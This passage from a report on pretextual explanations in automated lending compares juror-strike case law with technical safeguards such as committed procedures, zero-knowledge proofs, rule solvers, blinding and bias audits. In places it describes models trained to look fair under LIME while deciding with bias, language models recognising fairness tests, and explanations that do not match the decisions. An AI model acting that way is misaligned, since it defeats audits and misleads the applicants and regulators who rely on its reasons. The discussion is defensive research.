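*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) is an example of a court taking the third step seriously. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the same four murders, with the same lead prosecutor each time. At the sixth trial, the prosecution removed five of the six Black potential jurors it could have removed. It said it removed one of them, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same shop as Flowers's father. Many people in the small town had such connections, including several white jurors, but the prosecution did not ask those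 jurors individual follow-up questions about them.

The Supreme Court compared these jurors side by side and treated the difference in treatment as evidence that the reason was a pretext. It did not require a perfect match. It had explained in an earlier case that a defendant who had to find an identical white juror could never win, because people are not identical. Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs are stricter, since they allow no legitimate difference. A court can accept a looser match because it doesn't treat the comparison as proof by itself. In Flowers's case, the Court also relied on the history of the earlier trials and on the prosecution's false statements about Black jurors.

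The Court found further evidence in the prosecution's questioning. Prosecutors asked the five Black people they removed 145 questions, about 29 each, and asked the eleven white jurors who served 12 questions in total. The Court observed that a prosecutor can use such questioning to look for a reason to offer later. A bank could do something similar by asking applicants from certain districts for more documents, or by running its explanation tool more often on their files. An auditor could count those requests and runs without having to judge any of the bank's reasons. None of the sources on AI discussed here proposes this check, and it would require records that banks have no general duty to keep.

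The legal comparison worked for Flowers partly because everyone involved could see the same jurors. His lawyers heard each juror's answers, knew each juror's race and knew whom the prosecution had kept, and transcripts preserved all of this for the appeal. Anna knows only her own application and its result, while the bank holds the other files. Even with the transcripts, the final ruling came 23 years after the murders, and such a procedure is too slow to protect people from a model that refuses thousands of applications a month.

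## Safeguards and what each leaves open

In the juror cases, judges had to work out years later what a prosecutor had done. Most technical safeguards that researchers propose take effect earlier, by removing some of the freedom that makes it easy to produce a convenient reason. The mildest stop the bank from changing how it explains decisions from one applicant to the next, but don't change the model. Stronger ones restrict the model itself or the facts it can use. Outcome audits test the bank's decisions rather than its reasons.

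### Fixing the procedure in advance

Suppose that an explanation tool names Anna's postcode in 90% of its runs. If the bank runs the tool once, it has a 10% chance of getting an explanation without the postcode. If it can run the tool twenty times and keep the result it likes best, the chance is 88%. A bank that had to fix the random seed before it saw her application would be back at 10%. (The seed is the number that determines the tool's supposedly random choices.)

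Because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends removing the choices that make it possible. A bank that followed its advice would do roughly this:

1. It writes down the model, the explanation method, every setting, and the rule for ranking candidate explanations and breaking ties.
2. It states how long the search may run, counted in steps and not in minutes, since a faster computer gets further in a minute and may return a different explanation.
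3. It takes its seeds from a list declared in advance, or combines the results of several seeds.
4. It gives an auditor everything she needs to rerun the procedure and get the same explanations.

The bank also needs a way to prove later that it hasn't changed the file. It could deposit the file with a regulator, or publish a *hash*, a short string calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Either step would hold the bank to its method, much as *Chenery* holds an agency to the grounds it gave at the time. The bank could no longer choose its ranking rule after seeing the candidate explanations.

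The bank can still choose which procedure to commit to. It doesn't know in advance that Anna will apply, but it knows what its applicants are like. It could try fifty procedures on last year's files and commit to the one whose explanations mention postcodes least often. Every explanation it sent afterwards would be reproducible and correctly ranked, but the file would contain no record of the other forty-nine procedures.

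For this reason the paper also recommends that regulators agree on standard procedures for each field. A standard for banking would cover the ranking rule, the kinds of model, the explanation methods and the changes an explanation may suggest. This seems the more important half of the advice, since a bank's commitment to a procedure helps only if the procedure is good. But banks would presumably have a large say in writing the standard. The paper's experiments show how much room for abuse the current freedom leaves, but they do not test whether standards would reduce it.

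### Proving that the bank ran it

An auditor can rerun a procedure only if the bank lets her use the model, and banks usually keep their models secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The bank produces a short file that anyone can check and that would be practically impossible to produce if the statement were false.

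Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to LIME, the method that fits a simple formula around a single case. With Anna as the customer, their system would work as follows:

1. The bank publishes a *commitment* to its model, a string that hides the model's weights but that the bank cannot later match to any other weights. It also commits to a secret random number.
2. Anna sends her application together with a random number of her own.
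3. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the seed for generating several hundred imaginary applicants who resemble her. Neither side can steer the sum.
4. The bank runs the model on these applicants and fits the formula to the results.
5. Anna receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that the bank computed the explanation as declared, with the committed model. Her software checks the proof.

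The difficulty is that proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. Yadav and colleagues save some of that computing by proving that the formula fits almost as well as any formula could, instead of proving every step of the search for it. They tested the system on two credit datasets and the Adult census data. With small neural networks and the standard version of LIME, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. At that rate, a bank could produce proofs for 5,000 refusals in about 125 hours on one large server.

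But those networks had two layers of 16 units and a few hundred weights, whereas language models have billions. An earlier system, FairProof, proves that sensitive characteristics do not affect a model's output around a given case, but according to *Certified but Private* (2026), the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

A valid proof shows Anna that the bank did not swap models, choose a favourable seed or misreport the result, but not that LIME was a good way to explain the decision or that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to give biased decisions and innocuous explanations, and that it would pass their system's checks. This works because LIME tests the model on made-up applicants, many of them unlike any real person. A model can learn to rely on postcodes for realistic applicants and on income for unrealistic ones,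 and LIME's explanations will then mostly cite income.

To rule that out, the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. Such proofs exist, but *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes them as showing only that someone trained a model correctly on a particular dataset. Showing that the dataset is authentic requires a trusted source or another proof. Cryptographic certificates of fairness have a similar weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) finds that a company can forge the data behind several of them if it can choose the data for the fairness check. One of these systems, OATH, reduces the danger by involving customers. The auditor receives sealed records of their queries and the answers they got, and can later check that the answers came from the certified model.

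A bank could also use the same cryptography to prove what the model would have decided if Anna's form had shown a different postcode, which would be more useful to her than a LIME formula. ExpProof already has to prove the model's answers for hundreds of imaginary applicants, so proving one more should take little extra computation. The bank would have no reason to volunteer this proof, and a law would have to specify which changes an applicant can ask about.

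### Models that people can read

An *inherently interpretable* model is one that people can follow directly, such as a scorecard that adds up points or a decision tree with a few branches. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models instead of black boxes explained afterwards. According to Leonelli's summary in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and come with no formal guarantee of accountability. If the bank uses a scorecard, the points Anna got for each answer are the whole calculation, so nobody has to build a second model to describe it.

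Replacing a black box with a simple model may reduce accuracy slightly on ordinary tables of data, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to simple models. When Bordt and colleagues tested both on the German Credit data, a black box built from many decision trees predicted credit risk correctly for 76% of people, and logistic regression, which works much like a scorecard, did so for 74%. About 70% of the people in the data are good risks, so predicting that everyone will repay would be right nearly as often as either model. The gap of two percentage points could be due to chance, since the dataset has 1,000 people. A bank with millions of records might lose more accuracy by giving up its black box, and some of the extra errors would be refusals of applicants who would have repaid.

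Leonelli raises a different objection, that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. This is true of reading an application letter or a medical file, but the language model doesn't necessarily have to make the decision as well.

Readable models also leave the bank more freedom than people might expect. The scorecard in Anna's invented case was a simple sum, but the bank could still list either her income or her postcode as the first reason by changing the group it compared her with. The bank also decides which facts earn points. If a scorecard deducts points for a postcode, people can see that the postcode counts, but not why the bank included it. And they can read the model only if the bank shows it to them. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than black boxes with added explanations, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had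 tested this in an adversarial setting.

### Deriving the decision from recorded facts

A language model can read a file and leave the decision to a program that applies written rules. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tests a system of this kind, VERDICT, on the task of deciding whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial:

1. A language model translates the trial's entry requirements into logical conditions, each linked to the sentence it came from.
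2. It looks for the relevant facts in the patient's record. It marks each one as observed, as filled in under a written policy for missing information, or as unresolved.
3. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. A second solver finds the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision.
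5. A language model turns all this into a readable explanation.

Both the decision and the reason come from the same set of conditions, so they cannot contradict each other within that set. Decisions and reasons match much less reliably in language models that decide and explain in prose. The researchers took patients whom such models had classified as ineligible, edited the records to remove the obstacles listed in the explanations, and ran the models again. The decision changed in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician who checked a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid, so bad edits account for some of the failures. But if Anna got a letter from such a system, she could follow it exactly and still have a good chance of being refused again.

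Putting the rules in the prompt doesn't solve this. The researchers gave language models an explicit policy for missing information and even applied it for them condition by condition, but the models' final decisions still followed it in only 71% to 81% of cases.

VERDICT was consistent without losing accuracy. Using GPT-4.1, it agreed with the reference answers for 90.2% of 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used only a language model. A panel of GPT-5 judges produced the reference answers, and a clinician checked only some of them. VERDICT also came first on a second benchmark with official human judgements, though all the patient records were synthetic.

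Some discretion returns in deciding how to handle missing information. VERDICT disagreed with the human judgements in 59 of 363 cases. In 31 of these it had read the requirements correctly but filled in missing information differently, and in 10 it had misread the text. A bank's policy might be to assume that an applicant has no income unless she proves it. The solver would apply this policy identically to everyone, and would refuse many self-employed people who could repay. The policy is at least on record, so an applicant can see and contest it.

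Biased reading is harder to catch, because the solver does not check the extracted facts. If Claude Sonnet 4 had been extracting facts for a solver from the janitor's loan application, it might have recorded his income as not credible in the version that described him as Caucasian and as credible in the other. The solver would then have reached opposite decisions, and the record of its logic would have shown no error in either case.

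Leonelli proposes a similar division of labour in which the rules are a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The network can detect when extracted facts don't fit together and send the language model back to the text. He illustrates the design with a benefits claim but does not present it as a finished system. He calls the translation from text to variables its most technically uncertain part. The consistency check would catch an applicant recorded as twelve years old with twenty years of work experience, but probably not a biased but plausible reading of someone's income. An auditor could look for such bias by submitting two files that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the extracted facts, which is easier than comparing two paragraphs of prose.

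### Hiding the forbidden fact

If a model must not use a person's race or sex, the obvious safeguard is to withhold that information. Another option is to instruct the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, each about whether to grant a person a loan, a promotion or something similar, and varied that person's race and sex to get 520 versions. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, answered yes or no. The table shows how much their answers differed on average from those they gave when the text mentioned neither race nor sex.

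| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a version without them, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The shifts are measured in the logarithm of the odds of answering yes. A shift of 1.34 raises a 50% chance of yes to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98%. Some of the shift may come from changes in wording, such as "they" for "he", rather than from race or sex.

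Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers. The instructions did reduce the models' average preference for some groups over others, although both models still favoured Black people under the first three. That reduction does little for an individual applicant. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men when it had no instruction and disfavoured them when it tried to answer as if it didn't know their sex.

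Christian and Mazor got much better results by letting each model see the answer of a fresh copy of itself that really did not know race or sex, because both had been left out of its prompt. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and no group still had a significant advantage.

The models were less reliable when they had to arrange the blind judgment themselves. They could send a rewritten scenario to a fresh copy, but GPT-4.1 did this only 24% of the time, even when told to ignore race and sex, and a third of its rewrites still contained "he" or "she". The models could also overrule the copy. In another experiment, where models judged disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict in 83% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A bank can avoid both problems by using ordinary software to remove the forbidden facts and making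 the blind copy's answer final.

Blinding a model to one fact doesn't remove the other facts that correlate with it. Suppose that 80% of minority applicants and 10% of other applicants live in a district where a bank's model refuses 40% of applicants, and that it refuses 20% elsewhere. The model is never given anyone's race, but it still refuses 36% of minority applicants and 22% of the others. The bank could remove the postcode too, but the applicant's school or employer may carry some of the same information, and without any such facts the model may no longer predict repayment well. Christian and Mazor themselves note that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact. For example, a two-year gap in a woman's employment looks different to a lender who knows she was on maternity leave.

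If a bank deletes race from its files, no one can calculate the 36% and the 22%. It would do better to keep race out of the model but store it where an auditor can use it.

### Auditing decisions

An auditor can check decisions by comparing group outcomes or testing paired inputs. To compare outcomes, she needs the decision and the race of every real applicant, but no access to the model. To test pairs, she has to submit made-up applications that differ in one respect and compare the results. In the invented example, pairs that differ only in race would get the same decision, because race isn't an input to the model. Pairs that differ only in postcode would show the effect of the district, and comparing outcomes would show the gap of 14 percentage points. She would still have to investigate whether people in that district really default more often, because the gap alone doesn't prove that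 the bank acted wrongly.

Comparing outcomes also requires many applicants when the gap is small. By a standard calculation, an auditor needs about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 36% and 22%. For a gap between 25% and 22%, about the average size of the unverbalised biases found in language models, she needs about 3,100 per group. A small lender may not get that many minority applicants even over several years, so paired tests may be the auditor's only option.

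The results of paired tests depend on how the tests are designed. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that the same language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

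The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. But being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or sex on ranking was 0.049. The difference could be chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran describe the effect of position as comparable to or larger than any demographic effect, but don't claim that it is reliably larger. Even so, an auditor who always listed the white applicant first would measure a bias caused by her own ordering of the list.

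Vohra and Ravikiran found other traps of the same kind. The models always ranked four applications equally when they differed only in names that signalled different races, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie might therefore mean that the model had no preference, that it recognised the test, or that it followed an instruction allowing equal ranks for equal candidates. To learn anything from the rankings, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. One of their checks also showed an apparent penalty of 0.32 for Black applicants, but only because the Black names had happened to be assigned to weaker applications. The penalty shrank to 0.01 when they used the same applications for each group.

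Vohra and Ravikiran's results are hard to reconcile with those of *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which found that five of seven models from 2025 favoured applicants with Black-sounding names for a software job. They found a 0.2-percentage-point difference in shortlisting in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their models were newer and mostly ran with reasoning switched off, and they used only twelve basic applications in each field. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Their audit could also have missed small effects. When they planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to test their method, it reliably detected only the larger ones.

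Auditors therefore have some of the freedom the county has when it searches for a reason to give Daniel. If an auditor ran 36 independent tests at the 5% level on a fair model, she would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, and a campaigner could report it. An auditor paid by the bank could show the model identical applications side by side and report perfect equality. The remedies resemble those for explanations. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before they collected any data, and they advise auditors to use several formats, plant a known bias, and check that every group received the same applications. They also warn that passing in one format does not show that a model would pass in the others.

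An honest auditor may also lack the means to test a system. Bordt and colleagues think that full access to code and training data would allow powerful tests in principle. In practice, one examiner might have to rerun or retrain a system that a large team built. If she has less access, the bank may show her a cleaner model than the one it uses on customers. A public commitment like ExpProof's would help with this, because she and Anna could check that their answers came from the same model.

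### Independent review and penalties

All these safeguards need someone who can demand the bank's records, and the bank needs a reason to comply. There is little evidence about how well this works. There seems to be no published experiment on whether independent review or the threat of a fine makes explanations of automated decisions more truthful.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If a misleading letter about a loan saves a bank €200 in complaints and staff time, and the regulator catches one such letter in a thousand, a bank that cares only about money will keep sending them unless the fine exceeds €200,000 a letter. Few regulators would fine a bank that much over one loan. If the regulator caught one letter in ten, a fine just over €2,000 would be enough.

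The chance of detection depends on what the regulator has to prove. To show that the job changes were not the real reason for refusing Anna, it must establish how the model reached its decision. It can show that the bank departed from a declared procedure just by rerunning the procedure and finding a mismatch. This is a good argument for having banks commit to a procedure in advance, even though the commitment doesn't show that the procedure is sound. Penalizing only false statements would encourage vague ones, since nobody can prove that an income isn't "modest". The bank would also need to face penalties for missing records and empty reasons.

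A reviewer of individual complaints also needs to be able to resubmit an application with changes, because Anna's form and letter alone would not show whether the postcode mattered.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance commitment | Choosing the method or seed after seeing the case | Committing to a convenient method | Experiments on the problem, not the remedy |
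| Cryptographic proof | Swapping models, misreporting a run | A biased model trained to look harmless | Works for very small models |
| Readable model | Showing a substitute for the real model | Choice of inputs, order of reasons | Little testing in adversarial contexts |
| Recorded derivation | A reason that differs from the decision rule | Reading the text, filling in missing facts | Good results on synthetic patient records |
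| Blinding | Direct use of race or sex | Proxies | Works if the model never sees the fact |
| Outcome audit | Hiding a pattern behind good letters | The auditor's choice of test | Strong method, results vary with design |
| Review and penalties | Ignoring the other safeguards at no cost | Low odds of detection, vague reasons | Almost none |
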